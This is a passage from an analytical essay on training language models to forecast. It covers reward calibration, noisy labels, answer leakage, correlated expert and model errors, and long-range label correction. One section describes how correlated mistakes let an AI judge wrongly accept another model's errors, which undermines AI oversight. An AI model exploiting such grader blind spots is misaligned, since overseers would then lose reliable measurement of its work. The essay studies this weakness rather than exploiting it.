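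None of these studies trained a matching model on market prices, so they can't show that outcomes are better labels than prices. Levy's outcome-trained models did badly, but they differed from the price-trained ones in other ways.

### Why outcome rewards go wrong

Each question gives only one noisy result. Xu and colleagues add that this result does little to show which steps of the model's research helped or hurt, and that training may teach the model to predict base rates. A model that can't yet tell likely events from unlikely ones scores best by giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of questions that resolve yes, which is 50% on a balanced set.

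Models' forecasts can also drift the other way, toward 0% and 100%. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced this to a division step in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the procedure that Levy used. The standard version subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70%, and the model answers 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. The table shows how far each answer's Brier score reward is above or below the group's average, and how strongly training favors each answer when yes and no results are weighted 70% and 30%.

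| Answer | If yes | If no | Average, undivided | Average, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | +0.005 | −0.66 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | +0.015 | −0.03 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.005 | +0.32 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | −0.025 | +0.38 |

Training favors 70%, the correct answer, when the rewards are not divided by their standard deviation, and 90% when they are. The standard deviation is 0.057 after a yes and 0.168 after a no, so the division enlarges the small reward for being confidently right about three times as much as the heavy penalty for a confident mistake.

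Ye and colleagues derive a formula for the probability that training favors in a large group. The formula divides each outcome's true chance by the spread of rewards under that outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Here it gives 87%. If the model's answers cluster tightly, the formula simplifies, and the favored odds equal the true odds multiplied by the odds of the current forecast. If the true chance is 70% and the model forecasts 70%, training pulls the forecast toward 84%, then 93%, then 97%. Forecasts end near 100% for any event with a true chance above 50%, and near 0% for any below 50%.

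Bereket and Leskovec saw this in a simulation with 20 categories of question. Standard GRPO produced a calibration error of 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Both versions matched 75% of the simulated results when a forecast above 50% counted as a yes, so a trainer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. When they trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments, the calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

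Forecasting models behave the same way. With the division, 39.3% of the forecasts from Turtel and colleagues' 2025 model were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it. Removing the division also caused some answers to turn into gibberish or mix English and Chinese, so the researchers added penalties for both. Ye and colleagues also tested removing the division and found better Brier and logarithmic scores but no significant difference in accuracy. They show that when a question has more than two possible answers, the division can flatten a forecast as well as sharpen it.

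### Win rates in place of single results

Another remedy is to make the label less noisy. Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate a team's chance of winning partway through an American football game. Rewarding the model on each game's result failed, so they replaced the result with the share of past teams that had won from a similar position. If 70 of 100 such teams won, for example, the label is 70%, with a standard error of about 5 points, whereas a single result has a standard deviation of 46 points.

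Training on outcomes had also corrupted the model's written reasoning. Singh and colleagues prevented this by having the model answer directly or by applying the training updates only to its final answer. The model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market, without any expert labels.

The method needs a long record of similar situations. Football has such a record, but a border dispute may resemble only four past cases, which would give its label a standard error of more than 20 percentage points. Widening the definition of "similar" reduces the noise but leaves out whatever makes the dispute unusual. A simple table of past results matched the language model's Brier score, so a trainer may not need a language model where win rates work best.

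### Which scoring rule to use as the reward

All proper scoring rules reward honest probabilities, but they penalize mistakes differently. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b with five of them on 7,076 questions generated from news, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. The last column below gives the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't.

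| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8), stressing low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8), stressing those near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards helped, and the choice among the first four made little difference to accuracy. Each row comes from a single training run, and when the researchers repeated the Brier and logarithmic runs, the small differences in score varied from run to run. A more stable difference was that the Brier-trained model drew more information from the evidence, while the logarithm-trained one gave more consistent answers to repeated questions. A user who can average several forecasts might therefore prefer the Brier version. Ranking improved much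 less than calibration, so simply recalibrating the untrained model might have achieved part of the gain.

### When the answer leaks

The main doubt about all these scores is whether the models were really forecasting. If leaked information reveals the answers to 5% of the questions, a model that would otherwise score 0.20 improves to 0.19. That 0.01 improvement is almost as large as the gap between Turtel and colleagues' 2025 model and o1.

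Search engines can leak later information even when results are limited to older pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got results about American politics, which search engines could have associated with that date only because of the 2021 attack on the Capitol. A model's stated knowledge cutoff is also unreliable, so its release date is a safer limit. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, gave the date of a mid-November meeting when the prompt said its knowledge extended to November, though it may have guessed the date from earlier reports.

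Questions written after the event can reveal their answers through their subject matter. News reports mostly describe things that happened, and some details would occur to nobody in advance. Paleka and colleagues cite a generated question about whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Even weak classifiers could correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in the collection that included it. Failed companies cause the opposite problem. They drop out of the news, so few questions cover their later results.

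Training can also leak answers. Mantic's test questions date from the second quarter of 2025, but its training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025. If a training question from October 2025 came with a summary mentioning that a minister had resigned in May, the model could have learned the answer to a test question about the resignation. Mantic tested on questions that the model had not seen, but its post doesn't mention removing later training questions that might reveal the answers. Any such leak would have helped the trained model but not the untrained models in the comparison.

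The other studies guarded more carefully against leaked information. Turtel and colleagues (2025) tested only on forecast dates after the last training question had resolved, and removed test questions when OpenAI's o3 found leaked information in the news. Chandak and colleagues and Ye and colleagues searched fixed monthly news archives, which later edits can't change. Afifi and colleagues checked each search result with a date filter and another language model.

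However, strict filtering can leave a model with little evidence. In one of Afifi and colleagues' recorded attempts, a model had to forecast in June 2026 whether Donald Trump would hold a diplomatic meeting with Iran that month. The filter rejected two pages that the model tried to open, and one search returned only an article from August 2024. Missing evidence may partly explain why every model scored worse than it would have by always guessing 50%. The only complete protection against leaks is to record forecasts before the events, which again means waiting for the outcomes.

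### What stays scarce

Generated questions largely solve the shortage for public events that resolve within weeks or months. They may also help with moderately rare events. Among 10,000 unrelated questions with a true chance of 1%, about 100 will resolve yes, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point. But the trainer has to include the many events that didn't happen, which news articles seldom mention. The estimate can also be less precise because questions from the same months are seldom unrelated.

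Training on outcomes alone can't use distant questions, because each question must resolve between the model's knowledge cutoff and the day of training. Mantic's questions cover 17 months, and some of them become unusable with each new model that has a later cutoff. Training in date order, as Turtel and colleagues did in 2025, prevents later events from revealing earlier outcomes, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it teaches the model to forecast only a short way ahead. Chandak and colleagues report that training made long-range forecasts more consistent, but more consistent forecasts aren't necessarily more accurate.

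More news doesn't help with conditional questions whose condition never comes true, or with disputes that have no agreed test. It also helps little with events that have almost no precedent, such as a nuclear war, or with matters that never become public, such as whether a secret negotiation nearly succeeded. A trainer who rejects expert labels has no substitute for them on these questions.

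## When experts and models are wrong together

For questions about human extinction or nuclear war, a trainer can use expert forecasts as labels but has almost no outcomes to check them against. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute collected many such forecasts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some of the tournament's near-term questions have since resolved, and on the ones with the most surprising outcomes, superforecasters and subject experts were wrong in the same direction. A model trained to agree with either group would have made the same mistakes.

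### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts, worked on 172 questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and other threats. Rose Hadshar and the Institute describe a four-stage process in which participants refined their forecasts in teams and wrote out their reasons. They could win prizes for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

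The tournament described in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. According to the post, nobody could collect a prize for correctly forecasting extinction, so offering one would be useless.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed pairing every distant question with a reciprocal one, so that forecasters would get feedback within days instead of decades. They advised organizers to treat scores on the reciprocal questions "warily", and to trust them only if they reduced noise or bias or helped predict real outcomes.

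According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), the median expert put the risk of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the risk of human extinction at 6%. The superforecasters' medians were 9% and 1%. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The two groups disagreed most about AI. In the table, "top scorers" are the 20% of each group with the best reciprocal scores.

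| Risk from AI by 2100 | All superforecasters | Top scorers among them | All AI experts | Top scorers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 1.82% | 12% | 3% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 0.088% | 3% | 0.24% |

Participants who were good at predicting the others' forecasts were less worried. A trainer who chose experts by reciprocal score would therefore cut the experts' label for extinction from 3% to 0.24%, based on five people. That change may not be justified, because reciprocal scores may not identify the more accurate forecasters. Hadshar and the Institute found that superforecasters scored higher because they were better at predicting one another, and that they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know one another's opinions.

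Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried everyone else was. That mistake lowers their reciprocal scores whether or not their worry is justified. Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views.

The choice of panel also affects more than one topic. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, which suggests that part of each forecast reflected a general outlook. If that outlook is wrong, it will distort the labels on all three topics.

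Even the answer format can produce a shared error. A reader of the announcement pointed out that in the project's survey of the public, people who stated extinction risks as odds gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An employee of the Institute replied that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. The employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, but nobody had tested that. Adding panel members would not reveal the problem, because they all fill in the same form.

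### What the first resolved questions revealed

Thirty-eight of the tournament's questions had resolved when the Forecasting Research Institute audited the forecasts in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to each of four AI results.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
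|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The experts were closer than the superforecasters on AI and further off on climate, perhaps because they expected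 faster technical change in general.

These opposite errors would partly cancel in a check that pooled AI and climate forecasts, so a trainer would have to think of separating the two topics before looking at the results.

The median of everyone's forecasts in the tournament was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, which is good evidence for averaging. The tournament gives little reason to prefer one kind of forecaster, because the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which chance could explain. Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individual participants did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. The median forecast probably did a little better than the no-change rule, but not better than the trend rule. Many questions were about unlikely events that didn't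 happen or quantities that move slowly, which favors simple rules.

The Institute also compared participants' accuracy on these questions with their views on risks by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. The 38 questions measure individual accuracy crudely, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected. Still, a trainer can't use these results to decide whether the worried or the unworried participants provide better labels.

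### Missed forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters made similar errors outside the tournament. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies had slightly overestimated it. Some of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly about AI.

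| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
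| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd gives two reasons for underestimating the pace of progress. In early 2025, nobody knew whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so Todd often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Other forecasters looking at the same charts could easily have made both mistakes.

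The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 published AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Astral Codex Ten reported that in the summer of 2026, leading forecasters, both human and AI, gave about a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. On September 8, OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Problem about the equations of fluid flow. The Straits Times reported in *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* that thousands of AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours.

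On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026). The AI safety advocate Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035. Those forecasters already knew about the Navier–Stokes result and about OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

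Some forecasts about AI were accurate or too high. Todd says most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasts of about 90% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software, but the best scores ended the year near 80%. Todd also chose which forecasts to review, so they are not a random sample.

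### One large miss or a lasting bias?

A calibrated forecaster who gives many events a 5% chance will see one in twenty of them happen. Some of the experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten therefore see no problem with the missed AI forecasts. They argue that AI abilities tend to advance together, so dozens of misses may amount to a single piece of bad luck, and future forecasts may be no worse than those in other fields.

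The four tournament results show how much it matters whether outcomes are related. If they were unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening. But if the least likely result, the Olympiad medal, guaranteed the other three, the chance could be as high as 2.3%. A 1 in 32,000 result would discredit the forecasters, but even good forecasters should occasionally see something happen that they gave a 2.3% chance.

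Forecasts renewed every year provide a better test than a hundred forecasts made on the same day, which can all fail for one reason. Suppose that each January, knowing everything that has happened so far, forecasters give a 10% chance that progress will be as fast as it turns out to be. By their own numbers, the chance of this happening four years in a row is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Correlation between years can't explain such a streak, because each new forecast should already account for the earlier surprises, so a calibrated forecaster should not keep missing in the same direction.

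The evaluator also has to choose the subject in advance. If forecasters in 20 unrelated fields each correctly give a surprise a 5% chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the surprises will happen. Failed forecasts about AI are therefore weaker evidence of bias if the evaluator picked AI because those forecasts failed.

The record so far suggests that forecasters have a lasting tendency to underestimate AI's technical ability, at least in mathematics. Their forecasts were too low in the 2022 tournament, on the LEAP panel in 2025 and again in the summer of 2026, though they had more evidence of fast progress each time. A forecast of 2035 for the Riemann hypothesis, made after a Millennium Problem had already been solved, is hard to explain as the same bad luck. The evidence for a similar bias about AI's economic effects is much weaker. Todd reports making more accurate forecasts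 from the end of 2025, so forecasters may be able to correct the error once they understand it.

One proposed cause of superforecasters' errors about AI is the method that usually makes them successful. They start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the details of the case. Simply extrapolating from growth in computing power may work better for AI. If so, trend-based forecasters should keep beating superforecasters on new AI questions, whereas their advantage should disappear if it was due to luck.

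Raising every forecast about AI by a fixed amount would be a poor correction, and would have made the forecasts for SWE-Bench Verified worse. Staff at the Forecasting Research Institute told Astral Codex Ten that AI forecasters make roughly this mistake when a user asks them to assume fast progress. The forecasters raise their estimates on all questions about AI without working out what fast progress would imply for each one.

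### Three ways into the model

Models pick up experts' errors most directly through the training labels. A model trained on the superforecasters' answers would learn to give results like the four in the tournament an average chance of 9.7%. It could agree perfectly with the superforecasters, and a larger panel of them would only make it more confident in the same figure.

A trainer can add an error by misreading the labels. LEAP asked its members to predict what share of the panel would choose each of several scenarios for AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) at first presented these shares as probabilities, and the Institute changed the wording after readers objected. A share can be very different from a probability. For example, a candidate who expects 55% of the vote may have a 95% chance of winning.

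Models can also share experts' errors because they rely on the same evidence, even if they never see an expert label. The AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 had the same news and history as people did, and they anticipated developments on the Millennium Problems no better. Training on outcome labels doesn't necessarily remove this kind of error, because the model learns what usually happened during the period its training questions came from.

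The third route is grading. When one language model scores another's reasoning, as in Chai and colleagues' experiment, it can give an argument a high score because it would have produced the same one. How often this happens depends on how similar the two models' mistakes are.

### How similar are language models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

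Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues estimate that, in the first collection, two models of average accuracy from different companies share about 60% of their mistakes. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure rises to about 74%. A panel built from the best model of each leading company may therefore be less varied than it appears. One pair of models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time.

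*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for the models' accuracy and uses the probabilities they assign to each answer. It also found that model judges favor models similar to themselves.

Kim and colleagues show how shared mistakes distort grading. Suppose a judge model is right on 80 of 100 questions, a weaker model is right on 70 of those 80, and a stronger model is right on all 80 plus ten more. When either model and the judge are both wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. The judge then marks 82 of the weaker model's answers as correct, including 12 shared mistakes. It marks 86 of the stronger model's answers as correct, because it rejects ten right answers and accepts six wrong ones, so the measured gap between the two models is four points instead of 20.

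More recent models also tend to make the same mistakes as each other. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but with 15 models answering multiple-choice questions, some of those correct answers would be lucky guesses.

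Shared error is harder to measure in forecasts than in these questions, which all have known answers. In a third test by Kim and colleagues, 20 models rated how well résumés matched jobs, and the differences between their ratings and a person's had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation comes from the person, since any mistake in the human rating counts as an error for every model. Chance raises the correlation between forecasters' errors in the same way, but by much more. Suppose two forecasters each misjudge a true probability of 30%, typically by 10 points, and their mistakes are unrelated. Measured against the outcomes, their errors will still have a correlation of 0.95, because both miss by a wide margin whenever the unlikely result happens. An evaluator has to average out the luck over many similar questions to find the part that reflects shared judgment.

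Mantic reported in its post for Thinking Machines that training on outcomes can make a model's mistakes less similar to those of other models. Averaging GPT-5's forecasts with Gemini 3 Pro's helped little, but averaging either model's forecasts with those of Mantic's model improved them. In the best combination of the three, Mantic's model had 56% of the weight. Removing it from the best five-forecast combination worsened the results more than removing any other model except Grok 4.

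A model can also differ usefully without Mantic's training, as Grok 4 did. The result comes from a single tournament, and weights fitted to one set of questions usually perform worse on the next. A different forecast is not necessarily a better one on the questions that everybody gets wrong. Mantic compared overall accuracy and did not test whether its model avoided a bias that the other models shared with people.

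### When expert labels contain AI forecasts

Errors can now also pass from models to people. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the best human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. Good Judgment, the company that employs superforecasters, uses AI throughout its work, from writing questions to writing reports. If a trainer buys forecasts from such people, those forecasts are partly the output of language models.

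Using AI can improve each expert and still weaken the panel. Suppose ten experts make independent errors of 10 points, and an AI system makes an unrelated error of the same size. If every expert moves halfway toward the AI forecast, the typical errors change as follows:

| How the trainer collects the forecasts | One expert's error | Error of the panel's average |
|---|---|---|
| Experts work alone | 10.0 points | 3.2 points |
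| Each expert moves halfway toward the AI forecast | 7.1 points | 5.2 points |
| Experts work alone, and the trainer adds the AI forecast afterward | 10.0 points | 3.0 points |

Each expert in the second row is more accurate than before, but the average of their forecasts is less accurate because all ten now share the AI system's error. The experts also look more certain as a group, since the spread of their forecasts has halved. In the third row, the trainer counts the AI system as an eleventh forecaster. If the AI system's typical error were only 5 points, the second method would have an error of 3.0 points, slightly better than experts working alone, but the third would still be better, at 2.9.

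Experts' use of AI also inflates their agreement with the model. Suppose a milestone has a true probability of 40%, the experts' own estimate would be 20%, and the model's forecast is 10%. If the experts read that forecast and settle on 15% as the label, the gap between model and label falls from ten points to five, but the label is now 25 points from the true probability instead of 20. A developer who tracked only expert agreement would wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

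Market prices are incorporating AI forecasts too. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that FutureSearch, an AI forecasting company, had earned 6% on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi since June. A developer at Preseen, another such company, had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. Reporters hear more about winners, so these returns are weak evidence of how AI traders do in general. Preseen's cofounder Veniamin Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News that AI systems would soon dominate prediction markets. Toby Shevlane of Mantic was more cautious, saying that AI forecasting was probably already having a small effect on financial markets. Neither estimated how much of any price comes from AI.

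Unlike someone who only reads an AI forecast, a trader loses money by being wrong. On questions that resolve within weeks, AI traders with a poor method should run out of funds, and the remaining traders should make prices more accurate. A price can then be a better label even though it is partly model output. On questions that resolve in ten years, this correction comes too late, and traders who rely on a few similar models could keep a price wrong for a long time. A new model trained on that price would learn the earlier models' error, and its close match with the market would look like success.

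### Remedies and their limits

A more varied panel helps when its members err in different directions. Combining superforecasters with experts would not have helped much in the tournament, because all six results described above fell on the same side of both groups' forecasts. For hydrogen, the midpoint between the two median forecasts was $4.00, and the true price was $7.50. The combined forecasts would have improved on the superforecasters' for AI and on the experts' for climate, but a trainer would have done better by picking the more accurate group for each subject, which requires knowing outcomes.

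Recruitment limits variety as well. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement worry about these risks. Half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who remained may have differed from their colleagues in ways that affected their forecasts, so a group with varied job titles may still hold similar opinions.

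Trend lines and models trained on outcomes are useful additions because their errors have different sources from the experts' errors. When one of these forecasts differs sharply from the panel's, that question is worth checking first. The trainer cannot tell from the disagreement alone which forecast is wrong, because trend lines fail when a trend breaks, and a model trained on outcomes may be less accurate than the experts on subjects its training questions did not cover.

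Trainers can easily preserve the views of a dissenting minority. Suppose 80% of a panel gives a milestone a 2% chance and the other 20% gives it 60%. The median is 2%, which ignores the minority, and the mean is 13.6%. For a model trained with squared error, the mean is a better label than the median only if the true chance is above 7.8%. Trainers could also keep the whole distribution, as Dai and colleagues did, so that the model learns that the experts disagree.

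Giving the minority more weight than its numbers justify is risky without outcomes. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was among the few who predicted AI's success in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was right, but a large enough crowd will include someone who is right, and nobody can tell who until the result is known. In the Colombian law test, likewise, at least one model had the correct answer in about nine of every ten cases where the majority was wrong, but nobody could have identified it from the votes. Reciprocal scoring adds to the problem because it gives low scores to dissenters who expect others to share their view.

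The simplest defense against feedback is to record each expert's forecast before they see one from an AI system. The trainer can collect a second forecast afterward and measure how much the AI's forecast changed the expert's. But an expert who researches a question with a chatbot has already been influenced by its answers, and one who doesn't may miss important evidence. Banning AI would make experts' forecasts more independent but individually less accurate, and the ban would be hard to enforce on people who work at home.

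Old forecasts avoid the problem. The tournament stopped accepting updates on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its participants could not have relied on today's AI forecasters. Its superforecasters still gave AI only a 2.3% chance of the Olympiad result that it achieved less than three years later.

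## Whether checks on short-range questions say anything about long-range ones

Most outcome checks use questions that resolve within months, but trainers most need expert labels for questions that resolve decades from now. To correct long-range labels using short-range outcomes, a trainer has to assume that experts make similar errors at both horizons. Trainers can test that assumption only after long-range questions resolve, which has happened for one small set of forecasts made in 1988 and 1997.

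### The transfer assumption

Suppose experts' forecasts are too high by *b*ₛ on short-range questions and by *b*ₗ on long-range ones. A trainer who measures *b*ₛ and subtracts it from the long-range labels leaves an error of *b*ₗ − *b*ₛ. If the experts are 4 points too high on short-range questions and 6 points too high on long-range ones, the corrected labels are still 2 points too high. If the experts are instead 6 points too low on long-range questions, the corrected labels are 10 points too low.

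How much of the short-range bias to subtract from long-range forecasts depends on how closely it correlates with the long-range bias. Suppose that, across many subjects, the two biases vary equally around zero and have a correlation of *r*. The best correction is then to subtract *r* times the short-range bias, which reduces the expected squared long-range bias by a fraction *r*². Subtracting the whole short-range bias helps only if *r* is above 0.5. If *r* is 0.3, subtracting all of it increases the expected squared bias by 40%, while subtracting three-tenths of it reduces the expected squared bias by 9%. *r* can't be estimated by reweighting the resolved questions, because none of them is long-range.

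The same mistake can produce errors of different sizes at different horizons. If experts put a yearly risk at 2% when it is really 1%, their forecast is one point too high over one year and about 17 points too high over 25 years, because the true 25-year chance is about 22% and their yearly figure implies about 40%. Subtracting one point from the 25-year forecast would barely help, whereas correcting the yearly rate would remove the whole error.

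Other experts may forecast the near future correctly but extrapolate from it badly. If an event has a 10% chance in every five-year period, it has a 41% chance over 25 years. An expert who answers 10% for five years and 15% for 25 is wrong about the longer period, but no number of five-year checks will reveal the error.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Participants estimated the chance that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power, with a test explosion as proof, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast 40 possible border changes through secession, force or negotiation. Four people in the 1988 group and eleven in the 1997 group specialized in nuclear weapons,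 and nine in the 1997 group specialized in border conflicts.

The researchers compared them with two simple rules. One predicts that nothing will change. The other gives every question a probability equal to the share of events that happened by that date, which nobody could have known in advance. The table shows Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Subject and horizon | No change | Actual event rate | Non-specialists | Specialists |
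|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. Non-specialists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, specialists had no advantage, although both groups beat both rules.

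A trainer who looked only at the five-year nuclear forecasts would have undervalued the specialists. They scored the same as the two simple rules at five years because almost nothing had happened yet, and they did better only at 10 and 25 years. The best way to combine forecasts also changed with the horizon. A statistical method that allows for forecasters knowing different things did best at 5 and 10 years, but a plain average was slightly better at 25.

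Tetlock and colleagues also report how far the average forecast was above or below the actual event rate, which allows a direct test of the transfer assumption. The last column shows the 25-year bias that would have remained if a trainer had subtracted the five-year bias.

| Forecasters | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Bias left at 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, everyone | +2 points | 0 | +6 | +4 |
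| Nuclear weapons, specialists | +1 | −1 | +4 | +3 |
| Borders, everyone | −3 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| Borders, specialists | −4 | −2 | −4 | 0 |

The five-year correction would have removed all the measured bias on borders and at most a third of it on nuclear weapons. A correction based on the ten-year forecasts would have removed less bias in every row, and would have made the nuclear specialists' labels slightly worse. As in the 2022 tournament, the errors on the two subjects were in opposite directions, so each subject would have needed its own correction.

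These results are mildly encouraging, but they rest on very few events. India, Pakistan and North Korea account for every yes among the nuclear questions, and because history ran only once, luck could move the event rate by as much as five points. The horizons also overlap, since a border that changed within five years also counts as changed within 25. About four of the nine border changes therefore affect both measurements. This overlap doesn't help a trainer who checks one set of questions and corrects a different set.

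The forecasts were also rough. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were 0%. Those who gave at least 10% for the first five years usually raised their later forecasts by less than a constant risk would imply, though the nuclear specialists came close. The researchers had chosen slow-changing subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of success.

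### Habits that last and habits that mislead

Short-range accuracy might carry over to long-range questions because good forecasters ask questions that stay useful. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear specialists may have needed to ask only whether a country had an active weapons program, whether it believed its survival was at risk, and whether alliances could reassure it or sanctions or aid could change its mind. The answers in 1997 were informative about both 2002 and 2022. Accuracy also declined more slowly on nuclear weapons, where specialists had an early advantage, than on borders, where they had none. Tetlock and colleagues add that giving a good record no weight means assuming with complete certainty that the future will break with the past.

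Sempere argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that short-range practice can teach the wrong lessons. Expecting things to change slowly works well over a few months but may fail over decades. In Sempere's example, a worldwide catastrophe has a 2% chance each year. There is a 60% chance that 25 years will pass without one, and in that case a forecaster who said 0% every year would have the best record. If a trainer then asked that forecaster for the chance of a catastrophe in the next 25 years, the forecaster would answer 0%, when the true chance is 40%.

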